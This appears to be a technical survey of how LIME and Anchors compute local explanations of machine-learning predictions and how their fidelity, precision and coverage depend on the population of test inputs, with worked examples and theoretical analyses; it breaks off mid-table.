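# How faithful and precise LIME and Anchors explanations are on unseen inputs

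## What a local explanation claims, and on which inputs it can be tested

LIME and Anchors are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016 and Anchors in 2018. Both methods change the input many times, record how the model's output changes, and summarize the results in a form short enough to read. LIME returns a list of features, such as words or table columns, each with a positive or negative weight, while Anchors returns an if-then rule.

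The difference between LIME and Anchors explanations matters most when a reader applies them to a new input. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network labels "This movie is not bad." as positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. That weight is reasonable for this sentence, because without "not" the review would call the movie bad. But a reader who remembers "not" as a positive word will misjudge a review that contains "not good", where the word has no such effect. LIME's list of weights does not show where the weight for "not" stops applying. The anchor for the first review is the rule {"not", "bad"}. If a review contains both words, the network almost always predicts positive. A reader can easily see that this rule does not cover the "not good" review.

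### Black-box models and perturbation

LIME and Anchors treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading its outputs without examining how it computes them. The same explainer therefore works on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a bank's scoring system, but its only evidence about the model is input-output pairs.

Most models are too complicated to summarise as a whole, so LIME and Anchors explain one prediction at a time. These explanations are local, meaning that they should hold for inputs near the one explained. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term, because closeness can mean geometric distance, similarity of meaning or any other measure the user chooses.

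In practice, the inputs on which an explanation can be tested depend on the explainer's perturbation distribution, D, which it uses to generate changed versions of the explained input. For text, the 2018 paper keeps the words in the explanation's rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. For a table, it keeps the values in the columns that the rule mentions and fills in the rest of the row from the data. For a photograph, it keeps some patches and covers the rest with a different picture, which the paper acknowledges is "quite unrealistic".

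LIME fits a simple surrogate model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the model's outputs on perturbed versions of the input being explained. Samples closer to that input count for more in the fit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache have positive weights, and the absence of fatigue has a negative one. As a claim about the model, these weights mean that its output is roughly the weighted sum for inputs close to this patient's.

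An anchor is instead a claim that, as long as certain features of the input stay the same, changes to the others will almost never alter the prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which describes an early version of the method, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts that they do not, whatever the other columns contain. The rule does not cover people with more education, who may get the same prediction for some other reason.

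### Fidelity, faithfulness, precision and coverage

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Researchers can measure it for labels by counting how often the two agree, and for probabilities they commonly use R², which equals 1 for a perfect match. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses to make its predictions.

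Researchers do not use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" consistently. The LIME paper calls an explanation "locally faithful" if it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which this report calls fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, defines fidelity as reflecting the model's "true reasoning", which this report calls faithfulness. *s-LIME* (2022) uses "fidelity" for both matching outputs near the input and agreeing with a known list of important features. The calculation a study performed is therefore a better guide to what it measured than the term in its title.

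Precision and coverage describe rules. Write f for the model, x for the explained input, A for the rule and z for another input. Then:

- precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), among inputs z that satisfy A;
- coverage(A) = the probability that an input z satisfies A.

In the 2018 paper, z is drawn from D in both lines. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least a chosen threshold, 95% in the paper's examples. Because it estimates precision from samples, it can guarantee the threshold only with high probability. There is a trade-off between precision and coverage. Adding a condition to a rule can never increase the set of inputs it covers, and a rule that repeats every feature of x is perfectly precise but, as *Nothing Else Matters* puts it, useless.

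LIME's precision and coverage can't be measured until someone decides when a reader may apply the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues say that readers should ideally apply them only to nearby examples, but that nobody knows which distance or cut-off real readers would use. Any figure for LIME's coverage therefore depends on a researcher's assumption about how people read a list of weights. The same paper defines "human precision" as the share of people's confident predictions about the model that turn out right. A precise rule can still produce low human precision if people misapply it.

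High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gives an example in which two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, distributed symmetrically around zero. The model uses only x₂ and outputs 1 when it is zero or more. The explanation is "the output is 1 when x₁ is zero or more". It matches the model's output on the whole population, so its fidelity is perfect, but it is based on a feature the model does not use. Lakkaraju and Bastani are concerned with a model that relies on a prohibited attribute such as race, and an explanation that mentions only an acceptable proxy for it.

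A single artificial input is enough to reveal the error. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model outputs 0 while the explanation gives 1. More data from the same population will not reveal it, because x₁ and x₂ always match there. *MAnchors* (2025), a method for speeding up Anchors, describes precision and coverage as together measuring how faithful an explanation is. That claim is too strong when the inputs come from this population, because the rule "x₁ is zero or more" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of one half even though it is wrong about the model.

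Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because a researcher who sees only a model's outputs has to infer what the model uses from how it responds to altered inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify three choices in any such test: what the explanation claims about the model, which inputs to compare, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", either word alone is enough for a positive label, and an explanation picks out "superb". The explanation passes a test that keeps only "superb", because the score stays positive, but fails a test that deletes "superb", because "wonderful" keeps the score almost unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two kinds of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.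 They conclude that a general demand for faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that these have to be settled by how the explanation will be used. An anchor claims only that its features are sufficient for the prediction, so the deletion test checks a claim that the anchor does not make.

### Three populations of test inputs

An unseen instance is an input not used to compute the explanation. Such inputs can come from three populations, and a rule can pass a test on one population but fail it on another.

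A researcher can test an explanation on fresh samples from the perturbation distribution by running the explainer's own sampling procedure again. This tests whether the explainer met its own objective. The samples have to be new because reusing the ones that produced the weights, as the LIME paper proposes, is likely to overstate faithfulness.

The perturbation distribution also varies between papers and implementations. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a single parameter sets the range of inputs tested, from all possible inputs, equally weighted, to the explained input alone. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measures fidelity inside a chosen radius, so the score depends on the radius. *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that the Anchors software by default replaces words with a placeholder token, not with similar words as in the Anchors paper.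 A rule's 95% precision under that default therefore applies to reviews with placeholders in them. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a rival local explainer, scores each baseline method on samples from that method's own neighbourhood, so the scores being compared come from different inputs.

**Held-out real data** consists of examples that researchers use neither to train the model nor to compute explanations. In their 2018 experiments on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on one part of the data, explained predictions from a second part and applied the explanations to a third. Testing on held-out data comes closest to how a reader uses an explanation in practice. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) accordingly defines an anchor's precision over the inputs "that arise in practice" rather than over D.

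Real data also varies between populations. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. They advise checking an explainer on the population where people will use it before deploying it. LIME's surrogate often comes with no stated region of validity, so the tester also has to decide which held-out records to test it on.

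The strictest test covers **every possible input**. A rule passes only if it holds for all combinations of feature values, including those never recorded, so one counterexample is enough to fail it. A set of feature values that passes is called a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, and it fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) constructs a small dataset in which a rule holds for every record but fails over the whole feature space, because one combination of two feature values never occurs in the data.

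Such a failure may not matter in practice. Many possible inputs are absurd, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and a bank may not care what its model would do with one. But a sufficient reason has a precision of 100% on any population that contains inputs satisfying it, including future populations, while a precision estimated from a sample is not guaranteed to hold on other populations.

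Some researchers use a milder version of the exact test, in which they draw inputs uniformly from the whole feature space and report an average, which is still a measure of precision. A rule can score 99% on this measure and fail the exact test.

The rule "x₁ is zero or more" shows how far the three can diverge, even when the model and the definition of precision stay the same. On held-out records, the rule's precision is 100%. If the perturbation procedure keeps x₁ and takes x₂ from another record, as Anchors does with tabular data, precision falls to 50%, because x₂ is now as likely to be negative as positive. The rule does not hold for every possible input.

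A precision figure is therefore meaningful only when its population is stated, and many disputes in this literature arise because writers switch populations without saying so. Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors faithful "by construction", which is defensible for samples from D. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which computes abductive explanations for linear models, objects that Anchors is a sampling heuristic without worst-case guarantees. That is also correct, but Anchors' 95% threshold was never meant as such a guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) addresses the mismatch explicitly. It treats all points of the feature space as equally possible, so it runs Anchors twice, once with the training data and once with uniformly sampled inputs.

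Which population of inputs an explanation should be tested on depends on its use. US credit rules, which Shanklin and colleagues take as their case study, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give reasons that describe the factors "actually considered or scored". An explanation that matches the model on every past applicant but names x₁ when the model uses x₂ would break that requirement. To check for this, a lender would need inputs on which the two features differ, even if those inputs are unrealistic. Someone who only wants to predict the model's next thousand decisions on similar applicants could use the same explanation without error.

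Different kinds of study tend to test explanations on different inputs. Mathematical analyses of the two algorithms mostly concern the perturbation distribution, as *A Sea of Words* does. Fidelity tests around the explained input usually draw fresh samples from its neighbourhood. Studies with simulated readers use held-out data. Logic-based checks, such as those in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), cover every possible input. Experiments with people also often use held-out examples, but they measure human precision, which depends on the reader as much as on the explanation.

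## How LIME and Anchors compute an explanation

LIME and Anchors both first describe the input as a short list of parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or the patches of a photograph. LIME then draws one batch of samples with some of those parts changed and fits a weighted sum to the batch. Anchors searches through candidate rules and keeps sampling until it can identify which ones are precise enough.

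### LIME's weighted linear fit

A model may use inputs that a reader can't interpret, such as the three colour values of every pixel. LIME therefore describes each input in two ways. The model receives x, while x′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which recognisable parts of the input are present. Changing a 1 to a 0 removes a part, and LIME converts the altered string z′ back into a full input z to query the model.

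In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues generate each sample by drawing a random number and keeping that many of the parts present in x, chosen at random. Some samples lose a single word and others nearly all of them. LIME records the model's output f(z) for each sample, usually the probability of one class. If there are several classes, it explains each one separately.

Every sample then receives a weight that falls with its distance from the explained input:

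π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, dist is the cosine distance, which compares the mix of words in two documents. For images, it is the straight-line distance. The width σ sets the size of the local neighborhood. A sample at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02, so it barely affects the result.

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises the sum of two terms:

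Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The first term adds up the weighted squared differences between the model and the surrogate. The second, Ω, penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. Ribeiro and colleagues use weighted sums and limit each explanation to K features by setting Ω to zero for up to K features and to infinity above K. K was 10 in their simulations and 6 when they asked people to choose between two models.

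Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible subset, so LIME approximates the search with a lasso. This form of regression penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, more features get nonzero weights, and LIME selects K of them this way. It then refits the weights of those K features by least squares and returns them. A feature outside the K gets no weight, whether the model ignores it or LIME narrowly passed it over.

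The paper describes two kinds of model that this procedure cannot explain well. One is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of patches cannot explain that label because the tone covers the whole photograph. The other is a model whose output is strongly non-linear even close to x, so no weighted sum will match it there.

### Text, images and tables

For text, LIME uses the distinct words of the document as features. *A Sea of Words* points out that LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, whereas Anchors treats each occurrence separately. If a review contains "not" twice, LIME never queries the model on a version with only one "not".

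For images, the parts are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The 2016 paper greys out the missing ones. In the public code, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), each patch is removed with probability one half and by default filled with its own average colour. This differs from the paper's sampling scheme in a way that affects locality. With 72 patches, the number used in one of that paper's illustrations, almost every sample keeps between 24 and 48 patches, so the samples are hardly ever close to the original image. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) gives the other image defaults as a kernel width of 0.25 and ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

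The 2016 paper describes no version for tables, but the public software has one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how it treats numerical columns:

1. It cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and records the mean and variance inside each bin.
2. To generate a sample, it picks a bin at random for every column, with equal chances, and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
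3. It sets the feature for a column to 1 if the sample fell into the same bin as the explained input, and to 0 otherwise.
4. It weights each sample by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of columns whose bins differ and ν is the kernel width, and fits the weighted sum.

Each resulting weight applies to a range, such as "age between 28 and 37", not to a whole column. Distance is also coarse, because an income one dollar outside the explained person's bin counts as just as far away as the highest income in the data. The bins are equally likely to be sampled whatever the explained input is, so the samples spread over the whole table. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes them as resembling a global neighbourhood more than a local one, so the distance weights have to make the explanation local.

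### The condition an anchor has to meet

Anchors builds rules from conditions that are true of the explained input, such as "married" or "contains the word *bad*". With τ for the precision threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues require in the 2018 paper that anchors "satisfy the precision constraint with high probability":

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ in the condition is the minimum share of samples satisfying the rule that must get the same prediction, so τ = 0.95 requires at least 95%. The parameter δ is the risk that an unlucky set of samples makes a rule with precision below τ appear to meet it. This risk comes entirely from sampling, because a rule's true precision on D is fixed.

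For tabular data, the method in the 2018 Anchors paper copies the values of all the columns that the rule leaves free from a single row of a validation dataset. These values keep their relationships with one another, but not with the columns that the rule fixes. Tabular LIME draws each column separately, so it doesn't preserve relationships between columns.

Software for text often pursues a simpler objective than the one in the 2018 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues' early version from 2016 looked for the shortest sufficiently precise rule, and *A Sea of Words* found that the default text code still minimises length instead of maximising coverage. The two objectives are equivalent under that code's sampling, which replaces each word outside the rule with probability one half. If coverage is the chance that all k words of a rule survive in a random sample, it is 1/2ᵏ and depends only on the rule's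 length. The objectives can differ on real documents, because some words are much more common than others. *A Sea of Words* gives the example of a restaurant review with the anchor {"great", "not", "bad", "fine"}. The formula puts its coverage at about 6%, but 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words.

### The search for a rule

An input with 12 features has 4,096 possible rules, and a 30-word review has more than a billion. Checking them all is impractical, and an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the best local rule of this kind is inapproximable, meaning no efficient algorithm can guarantee a rule close to the best one in every case. Anchors therefore uses a heuristic search.

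The basic search builds a rule from the bottom up, starting with the empty rule, which applies to every input. At each step, it forms one candidate for each condition it could add, estimates the candidates' precision and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It stops when a rule passes the test.

Estimating precision takes most of the computation, because every sample requires a query to the model. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate rule would waste queries on obviously poor rules and leave it unclear which of the closely matched rules is best. The 2018 paper treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines with as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each play consists of drawing a sample that satisfies the rule and querying the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches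 the one being explained and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the rule's precision.

To choose which candidates to sample, Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's estimated precision. In every round it samples two rules: the one with the highest estimate, and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound and so is the most likely to overtake it. It stops once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the chosen rule A then satisfies

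P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

This guarantee applies to one step of the search. Under this guarantee, the chosen candidate is nearly as precise as the best one in its round, but even the best one's precision may be far below τ.

The confidence intervals come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how hard it is to mistake one probability for another:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

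Suppose a share p of n samples matched the explained prediction. In Alibi, Seldon's open-source explanation library, the confidence interval for the anchor's precision contains every q for which n · kl(p, q) is at most β. During the comparison of candidate anchors, β grows with the logarithms of their number and the number of rounds. The interval is narrow when p is close to 1, and a good anchor has a precision close to 1.

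After choosing a candidate rule, the algorithm checks its precision against the threshold τ. It keeps sampling until the lower bound rises above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound falls below τ, which means the rule needs another condition. For a single rule, Alibi uses β = ln(1/δ), and the number of samples needed then depends heavily on how close the precision is to τ. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, 59 samples are enough if the model gives the same prediction on all of them. The check takes about 120 samples if 99% of them agree, and about 2,700 if 96% agree.

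Alibi stops earlier than the paper's procedure would. It accepts a rule when the estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. At the usual threshold of 0.95, this therefore establishes with confidence only that the precision exceeds 0.90. A user who wants the published guarantee has to reduce that margin.

The one-rule-at-a-time search cannot undo a poor early choice, and it returns the first rule that passes the precision test, whatever its coverage. The full algorithm therefore uses beam search, which carries the B most precise candidates from each round to the next. Whenever a rule passes the precision test, the algorithm compares it with the best anchor so far and keeps the one with higher coverage. It also discards any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that anchor's, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

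Ribeiro and colleagues set τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and left the effects of the last three to future work. Alibi's version for tables has looser defaults, with δ at 0.1, the tolerance ε at 0.15 and the beam width B at 1, which reduces beam search to the one-rule search. Users can easily misread these settings because Alibi calls the tolerance "tau", the paper's symbol for the precision threshold.

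Even with a wide beam, Anchors may not return the best rule. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that the official code is not designed to do so. When the model is very confident about a text, several short rules may meet the precision threshold, and the code picks one of them at random. Two runs on the same review can then produce different but valid explanations.

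### A model with four features

We can calculate both explanations by hand for a small model with four binary features, a, b, c and d. The model outputs 1 if a and b are both 1 or if c and d are both 1. The input to explain is (1,1,1,0), for which the model outputs 1 because a and b are both 1. In this example, all 16 possible inputs are equally likely under D.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
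| {d=0} | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {a=1}, {b=1} or {c=1} | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| {a=1, c=1} | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {a=1, b=1} | 1 | 0.25 |
| {a=1, b=1, c=1} | 1 | 0.125 |

The precision of {a=1} is 0.625. Half the time b is 1, which is enough to keep the prediction the same. In the other half, c and d are both 1 a quarter of the time, which also keeps it the same.

The best anchor is {a=1, b=1}, but a search that keeps only one rule at a time can miss it. Three of the four single conditions tie at a precision of 0.625, so random sampling differences decide which one the search keeps. If it keeps c=1, the best extension adds a=1 or b=1 and raises precision to 0.75. The next step ends at {a=1, b=1, c=1}, which is perfectly precise but covers only half as many inputs as the best anchor. The condition c=1 remains only because the search chose it first, but a reader could mistake it for a reason behind the prediction.

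A beam of two avoids this. Any two of the three tied rules include {a=1} or {b=1}, and the next round extends one of those to {a=1, b=1}. Every longer rule covers at most 0.125 of the inputs, so the search stops there.

LIME's answer depends on how it weights the samples. If all 16 inputs count equally, the best-fitting sum is

g = −5/16 + 3/8 · (a + b + c + d)

The surrogate's output depends only on how many features are 1, and its weights don't show that the features work in pairs. Its R² is 4/7, or about 0.57. If we count g above 0.5 as an output of 1, the surrogate agrees with the model on 14 of the 16 inputs. It is wrong on (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), where the model outputs 1 but g is below 0.5. Tabular LIME would display the last feature as "d=0", its value in the explained input, with a weight of −3/8.

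Weighting samples by distance changes the fit considerably. Suppose a sample's weight is divided by four for each feature on which it differs from (1,1,1,0). The best fit then gives a and b a weight of 0.67 each, d a weight of 0.29 and c only 0.07. This surrogate is wrong on only one input, (0,0,1,1), which differs from the explained input in three features. A narrow kernel thus emphasizes the pair that produced this prediction, while a wide one averages over both pairs. In either case, the user sees four weights and cannot tell which kernel produced them unless the software reports it.

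The precision of a rule also depends on the population. If the model and the rule {a=1} stay the same, but b is 1 in 90% of the cases where a is 1, with c and d still independent and evenly split, the rule's precision rises from 0.625 to 0.925. At a threshold of 0.9, the rule would fail on the first population and pass on the second.

Anchors' own sampling for tables would give a different figure. It holds a at 1 and copies b, c and d from a random row, including rows where a is 0. If b is 1 in half of the rows where a is 0, it is 1 in 70% of all rows, and the estimated precision of {a=1} is 0.775. This estimate is right for D but too low for real cases where a is 1.

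### Predictions near a decision boundary

Some predictions have no short anchor. For example, a model might add up points for each feature and predict "high income" when the total passes a cut-off. If a rule leaves a feature free, that feature may take a value that earns fewer points. The rule can therefore leave features free only if the points they could lose together are less than the margin by which the explained person's total exceeds the cut-off. When the total is just above the cut-off, the rule must fix nearly every feature. Accepting 95% precision relaxes this slightly, since rare combinations of losses no longer matter.

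Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man from the adult dataset, census records commonly used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. He is a married high-school graduate between 28 and 37 with a blue-collar job, and the model gives him a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. His anchor has nine of twelve possible conditions: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. It leaves only his type of employer, capital gain and working hours free.

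Such a rule covers very few other people. If nine conditions each held independently for half the population, all nine would hold for about one person in 500. The paper acknowledges that this anchor reveals little about the model except that the decision boundary is close. It suggests that LIME's weights may be more useful in such a case, although readers could still apply them too widely. The weights at least show which features push the prediction up or down.

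Alibi's documentation treats a long anchor with small coverage as a possible sign that the input is near a decision boundary. It also explains that the anchor will be empty when the model gives almost every sample the same prediction, because a rule with no conditions is then already precise enough. This can happen if one class is much more common than the other.

For numerical columns, even the longest rule can miss the precision threshold. According to the 2018 paper, a rule that matches the input exactly is always a valid anchor, so the search must eventually find one. But software that divides columns into bins can fix only the bin, not the exact value. If the model's decision boundary runs through the bins that contain the explained person's values, samples that match every condition can still receive different predictions. When no rule reaches the threshold, Alibi returns the best one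 it found, so users have to check the reported precision before relying on it.

As the precision threshold rises, Anchors' rules become longer and cover less, much as they do closer to the boundary. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a rival tool for deriving rules, found this when it ran Anchors on 100 test inputs at several thresholds.

### Choosing which explanations to show

A local explanation covers a small part of a model's behaviour, and reading thousands of them is impractical. Both papers therefore include a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a few explanations that together cover as much of that behaviour as possible.

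For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues explain every input in a dataset and arrange the absolute weights in a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total, so a feature that matters for many inputs scores highly. The value of a selection is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one selected explanation:

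c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j with a non-zero weight in some explanation in V

The 2016 paper also calls this quantity "coverage", but it is a sum over features, not the share of inputs a rule applies to.

Finding the best selection of a given size is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. The procedure picks explanations one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most to the selection's value. An explanation adds nothing if all its features already appear in the selection, however important they are. The gain from adding an explanation never increases as the selection grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the step-by-step choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value. The method works directly for words, which mean the same thing in every document. Patches from different photographs have no such shared meaning, and the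 2016 paper leaves images for future work.

For anchors, submodular pick selects the rules that together apply to as many validation inputs as possible. Two anchors with opposite predictions may apply to the same input, a problem that lists of weights do not have. According to the 2018 paper, this is possible but unlikely, because each rule is highly precise and submodular pick favours rules with little overlap.

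High precision limits how often two rules can conflict. If a model has two classes, it must contradict one of the rules on every input where they predict different classes. When both rules have 95% precision on the same population, their overlap can therefore contain at most 5% of the first rule's inputs plus 5% of the second's. Two rules that each cover 10% of the population could conflict on up to 1% of it.

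*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looked for conflicts by repeating the 2018 setup with four types of model on three datasets, covering income, reoffending and loan repayment. It computed the anchors for the whole validation set and found overlapping rules with opposite predictions for every combination of dataset and model. Conflicts were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression. This weakens the argument from high precision, since precise rules evidently conflict when there are many of them. The study does not test the argument from submodular pick, because it compared all the anchors rather than a small selection chosen to avoid overlap.

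### The cost of the search

LIME's running time is easy to predict because the user sets the number of samples. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

How long Anchors takes depends on the input. Each added condition requires a new round of comparisons, and Anchors needs many more samples when candidates have similar precision or when a rule's precision is just above τ. Ribeiro and colleagues report times from a few seconds to a few minutes. In *ReasonX*'s tests, Anchors was 10 to 100 times slower than ReasonX, which reads its rules off a decision tree fitted to the model and so does not query the model during the search. However, the extra queries let Anchors return a rule for every input, while ReasonX sometimes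 returned none because its tree was not confident enough.

The search time of Anchors becomes a serious obstacle when the model is a large language model. *MAnchors* reports an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It reduces this time by reusing rules from earlier searches. Whenever it runs the ordinary search, it stores an intermediate rule with a precision of about 0.8, which is still general enough to suit other inputs. For a new input, it retrieves the rule stored for the most similar earlier input and replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule based on "best" in one review might become a rule based on "nice" in another. The ordinary search then resumes from that rule and adds conditions until the precision reaches the threshold.

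On Llama 3, this cut the average time to 59 seconds, 8.74 times faster, with 87% fewer samples. The speedup was smaller for models that are fast to query, at 1.7 to 2.1 times for random forests, boosted trees, a small neural network and an image classifier. For Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the speedup was 4.6 times on film reviews and 2.9 times on news articles.

The faster search produces longer and narrower rules. On Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With Gemma 2 on film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The search keeps a borrowed condition that does not quite fit the new input, then has to add others to make up for it. The greedy search gets stuck for the same reason in the four-feature example. Precision was nearly the same as with the original algorithm, but the experiments set δ to 0.6 for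 both methods, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. By the published formula, a δ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold.

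## Mathematical analyses of what the two algorithms return

A researcher can check an explainer by running it on a model so simple that the right explanation is obvious. If a classifier calls a review positive whenever the word "good" appears, the explanation should consist only of "good". For models this simple, researchers can often derive a formula for the explainer's output. Lopardo and colleagues argue that although it is hard or impossible to guarantee that an explainer behaves as it should on a state-of-the-art model, researchers can at least make sure that it works on models people already understand.

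Such evidence is lopsided. If an explainer goes wrong on a weighted sum, users of more complicated models have reason to worry, but one that gets the sum right may still fail on a neural network. The proofs about text are narrower still, because they mostly assume a model that reads TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is the number of times it occurs in the document, multiplied by a measure of its rarity:

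v = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

Here N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. These values do not depend on word order, so "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" give a model the same input.

### Anchors on if-then models

*A Sea of Words* analyses an idealised version of Anchors for text. Instead of the heuristic search, it considers every possible rule, keeps those that reach the precision threshold, keeps the shortest of these, and picks the most precise one that remains. The sampling is the default code's, with placeholders for missing words. A TF-IDF model has no entry for the placeholder, so replacing a word amounts to deleting it. If a word occurs m times and the rule fixes a of those occurrences, the number left in a sample is

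a + Bin(m − a, ½)

where Bin(k, ½) is the number of heads in k coin tosses.

If the model ignores a word, the idealised anchor never contains it, because dropping the word shortens the rule without changing its precision. The default code can still include such words. In 100 runs on a model with a coefficient of zero for "indie", the word appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, which the paper attributes to the heuristic search.

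The second result concerns a model that predicts "positive" only if a review contains every word on a list. At a threshold of 95%, the anchor is the complete list as long as no listed word occurs more than four times in the review. A word that occurs more often can drop out. Suppose the list is "very" and "good", and the review contains "good" once and "very" m times. Under the rule {"good"}, the prediction changes only if a sample loses every "very", so the rule's precision is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. This is 93.8% for m = 4, below the threshold, and 96.9% for m = 5, above it. In runs of the default code on such reviews, "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor at the fifth occurrence.

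This happens because each occurrence of a word is deleted separately. The rule {"good"} has a precision of 96.9% on D, but if only a tenth of the real, unseen reviews that contain "good" also contain "very", its precision there is 10%. The rule can also omit several required words at once. If a model requires three words that occur six, five and one times, the rule with only the third has a precision of 63/64 × 31/32, or 95.4%. Short texts mostly avoid this problem, since words in the paper's restaurant reviews rarely occur more than three times, but some words in its longer Yelp reviews occur more than ten times.

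### Anchors on linear classifiers

A linear classifier adds up λ · m · v over the words of a review, where λ is the word's coefficient, adds an intercept λ₀, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. For such a model, *A Sea of Words* approximates an anchor's precision by

Φ( (λ₀ + ½ Σ λv(m + a)) / (½ √(Σ λ²v²(m − a))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem assumes that every word has a non-zero coefficient and that the anchor contains at most half of the review. The numerator is the average score of the samples, and the denominator is their spread. Fixing a word with a positive coefficient raises the average and narrows the spread, so it helps on both counts.

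For example, a review might have 20 different words, of which 12 each add 1 to the score and 8 each subtract 1, with an intercept of zero. The formula gives a precision of 81% for the empty rule, 92% for a rule with two positive words and 95.5% with three. An exact count gives only 92.8% for three words, so the anchor needs a fourth. The theorem allows much larger errors than this, because its error bound is at least 7.15/√d, where d is the number of distinct words. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take more than 20,000 distinct words. In the paper's simulations, the formula is much more accurate than the bound guarantees, even for short documents.

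Under the approximation, words with negative coefficients never enter the anchor. Words with positive coefficients enter in decreasing order of λv, all occurrences of one word before the next, until the rule reaches the threshold. The proof requires that the intercept is not too negative. A rare word can therefore enter before a common word with a larger coefficient. For example, in a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word found in 200 of them has v = 2.6, and a word found in four has v = 6.3. If "good" is the common word with a coefficient of 2 and "superb" is the rare one with a coefficient of 1, then "superb" enters first because its λv is 6.3, compared with 5.2 for "good".

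Experiments on real reviews tested the ranking by comparing each anchor found by the default code with the same number of top-ranked words. Further experiments used neural networks and replaced λ with the gradient, which is how quickly the network's output changes with the word's TF-IDF value. The scores below are Jaccard similarities, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

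| Model and documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic, model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network, probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
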